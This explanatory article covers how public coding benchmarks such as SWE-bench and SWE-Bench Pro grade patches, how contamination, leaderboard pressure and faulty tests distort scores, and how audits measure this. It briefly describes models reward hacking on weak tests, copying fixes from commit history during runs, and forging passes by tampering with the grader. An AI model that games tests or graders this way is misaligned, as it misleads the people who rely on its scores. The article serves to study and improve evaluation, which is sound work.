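# Public coding benchmarks as optimisation targets: how their tests and solutions enter training, and how to judge a score

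## How a coding benchmark grades a model, and what a pass can mean

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a program that decides whether each attempt succeeds. Companies that build large language models publish their scores on such benchmarks, and customers and researchers use the scores to compare models. The best-known benchmarks grade an attempt by running tests, which are short pieces of code that call the program under examination and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. An attempt succeeds if the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks with a successful attempt. Because nobody ordinarily reads the model's code, grading is inexpensive and repeatable, but people also end up treating a count of passed tests as a count of solved problems, and the two counts can differ in several ways.

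The main family of these benchmarks expanded as small exercises became too easy for models. HumanEval (2021) has 164 handwritten problems, most solvable in a few lines of self-contained code. SWE-bench (October 2023) has 2,294 tasks built from real bug reports and feature requests in twelve open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) is a subset of 500 of those tasks that software developers screened by hand. SWE-Bench Pro (September 2025), from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, with another 858 held back and 276 drawn from companies' private code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) cuts the public set to 642 cleaned tasks and adds a separate "Hard" split of 51. OpenAI recommended Verified and then Pro, but has withdrawn both recommendations.

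### One task, from issue to grade

Open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub keep public lists of issues, where users report bugs or ask for features. To fix an issue, a contributor submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. A merged pull request already contains most of what a benchmark task needs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept only those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files.

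One of the surviving tasks concerns Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation from Python code. The issue describes a section headed "Other Parameters" that one of Sphinx's extensions formats wrongly when a certain setting is on. A human contributor fixed this, and Jimenez and colleagues split the contributor's pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, which the model does not see. The remaining changes became the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution. The model starts from the base commit, the state of the project just before the fix. It also gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words across the benchmark. The text excludes comments posted after work on the pull request began, since they might give the solution away.

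To find out which tests matter, the team ran the hidden tests without the gold patch and then with it. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the bug is fixed. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that a fix hasn't broken something else. The team threw out every candidate task without a fail-to-pass test. They also threw out tasks whose tests call functions that first appear in the gold patch, because nobody could guess their names from the issue.

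The model's answer is a patch, a file listing which lines to change. The grader, the code that applies the hidden tests and reads the result (some papers call it the verifier), then goes through these steps:

1. It resets the project to the base commit and installs it with the right versions of everything it depends on.
2. It adds the hidden tests and applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit the code, the grader tries a simple automatic repair, and if that fails too the task scores zero.
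3. It runs the tests, which print a log, and translates the log into a list of tests with a pass or fail against each.
4. It compares that list with the stored lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Every test on both lists must appear and must have passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

A patch gets no partial credit. On the Sphinx task, SWE-Llama, a model trained by the same team, edited the correct function, but its patch made the function behave as though the setting were always on. One of the tests builds documentation with the setting off, so the patch failed, though a hurried human reviewer might well have accepted it.

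OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in SymPy, an algebra library, where a function crashes on one particular expression. The hidden test for this issue is sound. It calls the function on that expression and checks that the result is right. Any correct fix will pass, and it is hard to see how a patch that ignores the bug could.

For many tasks, a pass is weaker evidence than a reader would expect from the number of tests. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so the grader often relies on a single test to check that the bug is fixed. The grader also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it misses damage that only other test files would detect.

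SWE-Bench Pro keeps this format but uses larger tasks, with gold patches that average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in SWE-bench. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took the tasks from pairs of consecutive commits (saved states of a project) and had people write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each. They also had them include the names of functions that the tests call, where a solver would need them. The score, which Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard calls the resolve rate, still requires that the new tests pass and that nothing that worked before has broken.

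The biggest change since 2023 is in how the model works on a task. In the first experiments, the model read the issue and some files as plain text and wrote its patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks. Models now work inside a scaffold, a program that gives them tools and runs their steps, such as Claude Code or mini-swe-agent. They search the code, edit files and run commands in a container, an isolated machine image, and produce a trajectory, the full record of their steps. Changing the scaffold can affect a score as much as using a new model. On a 300-task subset called SWE-bench Lite, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Models that can run commands can also find things that earlier models, which only read text, could not reach.

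### The same kind of grader in training

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A company targets a benchmark score mildly when it tries several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best, and much more directly when it trains on tests.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning on tests, the developer gives the model tasks like those in SWE-bench, lets it attempt each one several times, runs the task's tests on every attempt, and adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the passing attempts becomes more likely. The reward therefore comes from the same kind of tests that produce a benchmark score. Deng and colleagues cite work showing that benchmark tasks of this type can be used for reinforcement learning as well as evaluation. *Arctic-SWE*,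 a research post from the data company Snowflake, reports that after a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained on a public collection of such tasks, the share of SWE-bench Verified it passed in a single attempt rose from 47.4% to 62.0%.

This procedure rewards any patch that passes, even if it is a bad fix. Snowflake audited three public training sets and found that nearly a third of the tasks accepted a wrong patch, so a model can earn full reward on those tasks for code that does not work. Earning a score or reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The gain on Verified is decent evidence that the small model learned something real, since those tasks were outside the training collection. But Verified uses the same kind of grader as the training did, so a habit that gets past weak tests in training may also get past them on Verified, and we can't tell from the score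 whether the model used that habit or skill.

### What a pass or a fail can mean

A grade has only two values, but at least eight different things can lie behind it.

| Grade | What happened | Effect on the score | Check that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | **Solved.** The model worked out a fix for the issue. | None | The four checks below find no other explanation |
| Pass | **Recalled.** The model reproduced a fix it had met in training. | Up | Test for exposure in training: see whether the model can produce the fix without the code, and whether it does worse on new or private tasks |
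| Pass | **Retrieved.** The model found the existing fix during the run. | Up | Read the trajectory, and run the task again with the project's later history and the web closed off |
| Pass | **Falsely accepted.** The patch is wrong or incomplete, but the tests are too weak to notice. | Up | Add stronger tests, and have people review patches that passed |
| Pass | **Forged.** The run interfered with the grader, which recorded a pass. | Up | See whether the grader can be satisfied without a solution, and grade on a clean machine |
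| Fail | **Real.** The patch does not fix the issue, or it breaks something. | None | The two checks below find no other explanation |
| Fail | **False rejection.** The patch is correct, but the tests demand something else. | Down | Have people compare the hidden tests with the issue text |
| Fail | **Environment fault.** The tests fail on this machine whatever the patch. | Down | Run the gold patch on the same machine, where it ought to pass |

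Recall comes from contamination, which is exposure during training to a benchmark's problems, fixes or tests. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2023 by comparing issues from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models and took this as a good sign, but every model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so there was very little recall to detect. By 2024 OpenAI thought large models had probably been exposed to the tasks in training, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites direct probing in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench gold patches far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. Solving and recall can be hard to separate, though. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of Verified, and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that a model has probably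 been exposed to a lot of Django's code and conventions. A human engineer who knew the project well would have a similar, legitimate advantage, whereas remembering a particular fix doesn't help with new bugs.

A model can pass by retrieving a solution it has not memorised. The copies of projects that Jimenez and colleagues made for SWE-bench keep each project's complete history. This was sensible for reproducibility and harmless while models only read text, but the history of a project whose bug has been fixed includes the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index after it found models copying solutions out of the commit history. Such a pass looks perfect from the grade alone, since the patch may match the gold patch word for word.

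False acceptance and forgery both let bad code pass, but better tests help only with false acceptance. In a false acceptance, the grader works as designed but the tests are too narrow. Brand and Denain warn that a patch can pass every test provided and still introduce new bugs, so scores on Verified may be too high. In a forgery, the tests may be good enough, but the grader's reading of their results can't be trusted. The grader relies on the log that the test run prints. If the tests run in the container where the model has been working, the grader also relies on the model not having changed anything there that affects the tests.

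A fail deserves the same suspicion as a pass, because a test can reject a valid solution. In one SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue reports that the library ignores an option the user has set. The maintainers decided to retire the option, and the hidden test passes only if the code prints their deprecation warning word for word. The model cannot see the discussion in which they settled on the wording. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve. The Decoder describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test required two.

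An environment fault, such as a missing component or a wrong version on the grading machine, can make a test fail whatever patch is submitted. The research organisation Epoch AI gives scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines. Two laboratories that both report a score on Verified may therefore have run slightly different versions of the benchmark.

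These errors can raise or lower a score, and they do not reliably cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models can each produce a correct fix for 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%, but bad tests and broken environments fail 40 of those fixes. The first model scores 260 out of 500, or 52%. The second has also memorised fixes for 40 tasks it could not otherwise solve, so it scores 60%. The second model's score matches its true ability only because its errors cancel, and the benchmark shows an eight-point gap between two equally skilled models.

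False rejections also limit how high a model can score without having seen the tests or solutions, so a very high score needs explaining. In the scikit-learn task, for example, a correct fix will almost certainly fail, so a model that passes has probably seen the maintainers' wording, either in training or during the run.

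## Judging how strongly the field is optimising for a benchmark

How much any of these errors distorts a score depends partly on how hard developers are working to raise it. If two benchmarks have equally good tests, but a few university groups use one and every large laboratory reports the other in its release tables, a high score on the second needs more checking. Outsiders can gauge this effort fairly well because much of the competition is public.

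### Why developers converge on the same tests

Developers converge on the same benchmark partly because automatic grading is cheap, but mainly because they need comparable scores. Customers can't compare a company's score on a benchmark that nobody else uses, so the company reports the benchmark its competitors report, which gives the next company the same reason to report it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Verified became a standard metric in the releases of leading models. OpenAI also tracks and forecasts this kind of coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, so similar scores can inform safety decisions as well as marketing.

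The scores' influence on purchases is harder to establish. Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *What's in a Benchmark?* that companies sometimes feature leaderboard results in publicity and product communications. This is evidence of what sellers expect buyers to care about, but very little evidence of how buyers choose.

Developers also use benchmarks long before release, because an automatic test suite is a convenient way to choose between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), mixtures of training data and scaffolds. The practice is documented for data mixtures. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers chose their training data through extensive trials that compared benchmark scores. This optimises a model for the benchmark even if no benchmark question enters the training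 data. In coding the optimisation is more direct, because developers now build training environments in the same format as the benchmarks. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, a survey by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), treats such data as both a test and a training resource.

### Signs of pressure on the SWE-bench leaderboards

Anyone can submit results to SWE-bench's public leaderboards. Martinez and Franch examined all 212 entries up to 18 September 2025 on two of them, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The entries came from 77 submitters. Companies made up 58% of the submitters, or 79% including university spin-offs and teams that mixed company and university researchers.

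| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 79 | 133 |
| Companies as a share of submitters | 51% | 64% |
| Share of entries from companies | 41% | 56% |
| Share of entries from large publicly traded companies | 9% | 19% |
| Share of entries with open source code | 67% | 62% |
| Median score | 32% | 46.6% |
| Best score | 60.3% | 76.8% |

Submitters moved quickly from SWE-bench Lite to the better-regarded SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, and by mid-November it had 41 entries, as many as Lite. As of September 2025, the latest Lite entry was from June. A move like this can suggest that submitters care about the score other people are watching, but they also had a good technical reason to switch, because OpenAI had screened the tasks in Verified.

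Growth in entries is another sign of optimisation, but some entries may serve other purposes. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) gives an earlier count of 79 entries on Verified in late May 2025, so the leaderboard gained 54 in under four months. Companies submitted 23 of those and single universities another 23. Most of the university entries are probably from Princeton, which submitted its mini-SWE-agent scaffold with 21 different models. Princeton's entries look more like a research group measuring variation between models than an attempt to top the leaderboard.

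It also helps to ask whether a submitter has something to sell. Of the 212 entries, 76 were linked to a product that the public can buy or use for free, most often a coding assistant. On Verified, entries with such a product had a median score of 55.8%, compared with 39.6% for non-commercial tools. Some of that gap may reflect bigger budgets and later submission dates. Martinez and Franch warn that the product on sale is not necessarily the system that produced the score.

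The number of attempts behind a score is perhaps the most useful thing to know, and the leaderboard doesn't show it. Martinez and Franch suggest that teams may test several models and submit only the best result, which would hide how much the results vary, but they do not measure how often this happens. Princeton does the opposite, with 21 entries that include bad results as well as good ones. On Verified, 18 entries (13%) do not even name the language model used. The lax rules may have helped attract companies that want to show a result without revealing their methods, so stricter rules could reduce the number of entries.

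The speed at which scores rise is the sign people notice first and the hardest to interpret. The best score on Verified rose by more than 20 percentage points in the year to September 2025, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro later went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either heavy optimisation or better models would produce rises like these, so a steep rise is a reason to run the checks but can't replace them.

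### Four ways in which a target goes wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a measure fails once people select for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Suppose a company tests twenty checkpoints of a coding model and releases the one with the highest score. That checkpoint is probably better than average, but its score is probably also due in part to luck or to having memorised a few more of the fixes, so it will tend to do worse on new bugs than on the benchmark.

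In extremal Goodhart, the measure follows the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extreme. A model that passes 50% of Verified is almost certainly a better programmer than one that passes 10%. Near the top, though, many of the remaining tasks resemble the scikit-learn one, and passing more of those is poor evidence of skill. Scores between 10% and 50% would not have revealed this change. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the break comes suddenly.

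Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with a goal but raising the measure does not itself advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a system trained to predict quality may learn to reward length, and choosing the answers it rates highest then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, general programming skill raises both a model's benchmark score and its usefulness at work. A team that trains its model on the conventions of the twelve SWE-bench projects can raise the score without improving that skill much.

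In the adversarial variant, someone or something games the measure. A developer could deliberately train on the published fixes, or a model could forge a pass. The 2022 scaling-law paper left this variant out of its experiments because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure, and it warned that its results might break down once models were. Coding agents now sometimes work on the machine that grades them, so people who evaluate them can no longer leave this variant out.

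### How much of a lead is ability

The regressional variant is the only one of the four that simple arithmetic can correct. Write a model's score as

score = ability + exposure

where exposure covers everything that raises the score without making the model better at fixing new bugs, such as remembered fixes and lucky runs. Assume that across the models under comparison ability (A) and exposure (E) are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. We see only the score, S, and want to know how much of one model's lead over another to credit to ability.

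For normal quantities the best estimate of A from S is a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of A and S divided by the variance of S. Exposure is independent of ability, so the covariance of A and S is just the variance of A. The variance of S is the sum of the two variances. The share of a lead that reflects ability is therefore

var(A) / (var(A) + var(E))

As a hypothetical example, if ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models and exposure has one of 5, ability accounts for 100 / (100 + 25), or 80%, of the variance in scores, and a ten-point lead reflects about eight points of ability. If the leading companies then catch up with one another until the standard deviation of ability is only 3 points, while that of exposure stays at 5, ability's share falls to 9 / (9 + 25), or 26%. A ten-point lead then reflects only about two and a half points of ability, even though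 nobody has cheated more than before and the tests are the same.

The top scores on a successful benchmark tend to end up close together. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Successive records were a few points apart, so exposure to the benchmark in training could have decided their order if it raised some models' scores a few points more than others'. A leaderboard can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't measure exposure.

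The same arithmetic applies when a company compares versions of its own model. Suppose it tests ten versions, with spreads of 3 points in ability and 5 in exposure. The best of the ten will on average score about 9 points above the mean, and only about 2.4 of those points will be ability. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, since a random pick would gain nothing on average, but it is a mistake to publish the score as though all 9 points were ability.

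The formula applies to leads between models, not to the scores themselves. If every model had memorised the same 40 fixes, exposure would not vary, so the formula would attribute every lead entirely to ability even though every score was too high. The formula also assumes that ability and exposure are independent, which is doubtful. A company with more money probably trains on more code, which makes its model both more capable and more exposed, and the true share can then be higher or lower than the formula's estimate. The formula also ignores the ceiling that bad tests put on scores, and developers who try harder to raise their scores when leads shrink.

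The most important assumption is probably that the discrepancy follows a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum, a measure equal to a goal plus a discrepancy, and finds that selecting on the measure does little damage when the discrepancy is normally distributed. The result changes if the discrepancy follows a power law, in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, and if its tail is thicker than the goal's. The measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among the highest scorers, because most of them scored high through a huge discrepancy. Exposure could plausibly be distributed in a similar way, since most developers pick up a few fixes by accident and one might train on all of them. A percentage can't exceed 100, so the theorem doesn't apply literally to a benchmark score, but a single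 heavily exposed model at the top of a table would mislead readers in the same way.

### Why heavy reuse did so little harm in older benchmarks

There is a serious argument that concern about optimising for benchmarks is overdone. Machine learning researchers tuned their systems against the same few test sets for years, and when others later checked for overfitting, they found little.

Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built a new test set for ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which researchers had competed for most of a decade. They followed the original procedure closely, but existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The models stayed in almost the same order, and a gain on the old test went with a larger gain on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their systems to the old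 images, the later gains should have shrunk on new ones. The team concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their position on a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the winner. A contestant who had merely fitted the public ranking would drop in the final one.

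These are the best direct tests of the fear that reuse alone makes a benchmark unreliable, and they count against it. However, reuse is only one way a test can reach a model. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking, lists three: training and test examples can come from a common source, test examples can be near-duplicates of training examples, and developers can query the same test set repeatedly and adapt to the scores. The Kaggle study mostly concerns the third, where each score gives developers little information about the test. A score on 500 tasks can take only 501 values, so it carries less information than the answers to nine yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't show which tasks the model failed.

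SWE-bench leaves all three routes open. Its tasks come from public projects whose other code and fixes are natural training material, and its gold patches are public too. Developers can run the grader themselves and see which tasks failed and on which tests. The answers to ImageNet's standard test images were also public, but researchers trained on a common training set and by convention left the test images out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that language models have no such common training set, since each developer chooses its own data. A developer that gathers public code in bulk can include the answers in its training data unintentionally.

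The 2019 results therefore apply most directly to tests that developers can query but not read. They give some reason to trust scores on the 858 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Scale AI holds back, provided those tasks stay private, but much less reason to trust scores on the public tasks.

### Where preparation ends and cheating begins

A developer can keep every benchmark problem out of its training data and still train for the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it "training on the test task" when a developer uses knowledge of how a test works to decide how to train. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test data, which everyone agrees is wrong. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban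 altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

Training for a benchmark's task can account for most of an apparent advance, whether or not the training is acceptable. The researchers tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computation by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and about 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested them all again. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. In the terms of the formula above, the additional training removed most of the spread in exposure.

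Memorised questions could also explain the original gap, so the team looked at two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, whose usual format does not show the model the list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage there. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in the MMLU style, with the four options listed, newer models had a large advantage. Because the questions had not changed, practice with the format explains this advantage better than memory of the questions does. When the researchers gave all the models equal practice, the average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved 21.

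These figures don't apply directly to SWE-bench, because its tasks are much longer and many of the leading models are closed, so an outsider can't give them all the same training. The distinction still applies, though. Training on bug reports from unrelated projects, with tests as the reward, is preparation. Training on the benchmark's gold patches is cheating if deliberate and contamination if accidental. Training on other Django issues is harder to classify, because it leaks no benchmark task, but nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django.

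Developers' own checks mostly look for the clear violation, which is training on copied or reworded benchmark problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check that compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can catch copied or reworded problems, but it does not measure how much practice a model has had at the kind of task on the test. Preparation may therefore have raised the score a lot even if the check finds nothing.

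Whether a reader should discount that gain depends on the work they have in mind. If it is fixing well-described bugs in popular Python projects, practice at exactly that is useful. For anything broader, Martinez and Franch advise testing on other benchmarks or in one's own setting. They cite a collection of 10,169 Python tasks on which resolve rates were much lower than on SWE-bench, though those tasks may be harder. A buyer whose code is not in Python has even less reason to expect the leaderboard figure to hold.

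## Checking whether the tests accept and reject the right solutions

A task's tests can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one. False rejections turn up among the tasks that strong models keep failing, while false acceptances are among the tasks that models pass, which auditors have no obvious reason to check. The easiest check is to run the gold patch and confirm that it passes. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) starts with this check on a newer benchmark. But tests that accept the gold patch can still reject other correct solutions or accept patches that fix nothing, and to find these faults an auditor has to read the code or write more tests.

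### Correct patches that fail on SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI put SWE-bench Verified together in 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, chosen because faults were most likely to show there. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault that an engineer flagged.

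The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required details of one implementation and failed other correct ones. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour missing from the task description. The other 7 (5.1%) had assorted faults.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. One of pylint's tools draws diagrams of a program's structure, but according to the issue, it ignores type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The gold patch adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model that fixes the diagrams perfectly but gives its helper another name fails before any test runs, because the test file won't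 load. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove such tasks, but both they and the 2024 reviewers let this one through.

In the SymPy example of a wide test, a contributor used one pull request to fix three separate issues with a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). The task description comes from only one of those issues, in which the function misses zero as a solution. The hidden tests come from the whole pull request, so they check all three fixes. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

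The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, which OpenAI chose because they looked suspicious. The share among the other 362 tasks is almost certainly lower. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is best read as a minimum because this audit did not cover the other tasks. The selection would also tend to miss tasks with weak tests, because o3 could easily pass them every time and so they would never reach the reviewers.

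### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro, and a competitor's

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Models did much more of the reading in this audit. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and records of models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed twice, in parallel.

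In one review, coding agents investigated each task with access to the project and its environment. They could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved anything the instructions left unclear. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and judged it from the instructions, the tests and the gold patch before reading the filter's analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

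OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. Three of them cause correct solutions to be rejected: overly strict tests, which OpenAI previously called narrow; underspecified instructions, which omit a requirement that the tests enforce and a solver could not reasonably infer; and misleading instructions, which point the model towards behaviour that the tests contradict. The fourth type is low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass.

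The engineers and the agents often disagreed about what was wrong with a task. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to give a task several labels. They differed most over low coverage, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low because the filter selected tasks partly using records of failures, and weak tests produce few failures.

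Datacurve, a startup, had made a similar complaint in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the task. Based on those judgments, the benchmark's grader accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat reports that the grader was wrong in about a third of trials, which is right only if both figures are shares of all trials. If they are instead shares of the wrong patches and the correct patches, respectively, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%.

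Thirty tasks is also a small sample, however many attempts each one gets, because wrong verdicts tend to cluster on the same tasks. For example, a test that requires a name not given in the task description will fail nearly every correct attempt. If the 24% reflects about seven bad tasks out of 30, the share of bad tasks in the whole benchmark could plausibly be between about 10% and 40%.

Datacurve had a commercial reason to want this result, because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. The same procedure gave DeepSWE error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%. But Datacurve published the tasks and trajectories for others to check, and OpenAI's later audit gives the rejection figure some support. Excluding low-coverage tasks, OpenAI's two reviews found that 23% to 25% of tasks reject correct work. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI counted tasks and Datacurve counted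 trials.

### How high an honest score can go

If a benchmark has N tasks and R of them reject correct solutions, a model that works out every fix for itself can pass at most N − R. On Verified the limit is 500 − 82 = 418 tasks, or 83.6%, provided all the unaudited tasks are sound. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, about 14 tasks lower. A model with that score either solves nearly every sound task or passes some unsound ones.

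For SWE-Bench Pro the low-coverage tasks have to go back in, because a correct patch will pass a weak test.

| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly low-coverage | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks that reject correct patches | 170 | 180 |
| Tasks that a correct patch can pass | 561 | 551 |
| Ceiling, as a share of 731 | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The best reported score on these tasks was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. OpenAI's agent review flagged 170 tasks as rejecting correct work, which leaves 561 fair ones. Even if the model passed every fair task, it must also have passed at least 26 flagged ones, or at least 36 by the engineers' count. If it passed 90% of the 561 fair tasks, which would be very good, it must have passed 82 of the 170 flagged ones, nearly half.

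Skill is unlikely to explain passes like these. The model may have learned the fix in training, found it during the run or exploited the grader. The reviewers may also have misjudged some of the tasks.

Some of the tasks counted as faulty may still be solvable. OpenAI describes those in Verified as extremely difficult or impossible, and models do sometimes solve extremely difficult tasks. A model can infer a project's naming habits from the surrounding code, and OpenAI concedes that some models might think of the pylint function by themselves. If a quarter of the 170 tasks were merely hard, the maximum score on Pro would rise to about 82.5%. A score of 80.3% would then be possible, but only for a model that failed almost none of the other tasks.

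Correcting other errors in the calculation would lower the ceiling. The table treats each task as having one main fault, but the engineers often saw several. A task they labelled low-coverage might also have an overly strict test, and then it shouldn't have gone back in. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag may contain faults too. The ceiling is therefore uncertain by several points in either direction. A score a few points above it doesn't prove that anybody cheated, but it is a reason to read the trajectories and see how the model passed the tasks on the broken list.

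### Why narrow tests reward memory

False rejection can make a benchmark harder for some models than for others, which is a more serious problem than making it unfairly hard for all of them. One Django task in Verified has hidden tests that require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which Django's release notes confirm.

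A test that requires a particular name strongly favours models that remember the fix. As a hypothetical example, if a model that has never seen the fix chooses the required name 2% of the time and a model that remembers it succeeds 80% of the time, a pass is forty times as likely from the second model. On a fair task that both can solve, the two models pass about equally often, so a pass is little evidence of memory. A wide test also favours memory, because only a model that knows the original pull request has a reason to make the two unrequested fixes in the SymPy function.

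The effect is strongest near the top of the scale, where few fair tasks are left to separate the leading models. On Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the preceding six months. Memory could have produced that rise, but we can't say that it did, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of those tasks earlier models had also solved. The problem affects other companies' models too, since OpenAI's separate probes recovered memorised details of some tasks from every leading model it tested.

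A list of tasks known to reject honest solutions is worth keeping even after a benchmark's owner drops them from the score, because a model that works out its own fixes should do very badly on them. One pass could be luck, but a model that passes dozens has probably had help. The later clean-up of SWE-Bench Pro removed many faulty tasks from the scored set, and they could still be used to detect such help.

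### Wrong patches that pass

Coding benchmarks accepted wrong code before SWE-bench existed. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that adds test inputs to HumanEval. A language model writes some of these inputs, and the system makes others by altering existing ones, for example by repeating an item in a list. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. Adding tests to SWE-bench is harder because a patch may change several files that depend on much other code, so the test writer must first work out where a new test belongs.

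Three studies have tried to measure false acceptance on SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared passing patches with gold patches by hand. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for about $1.60 a task. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran the existing tests that the grader skips and then generated new ones.

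| Study | Passing patches examined | Method | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one system, on the full SWE-bench | Three authors compared each with the gold patch | 78 (31%) |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 from the same system, on Verified | Same comparison | 25 (22%) |
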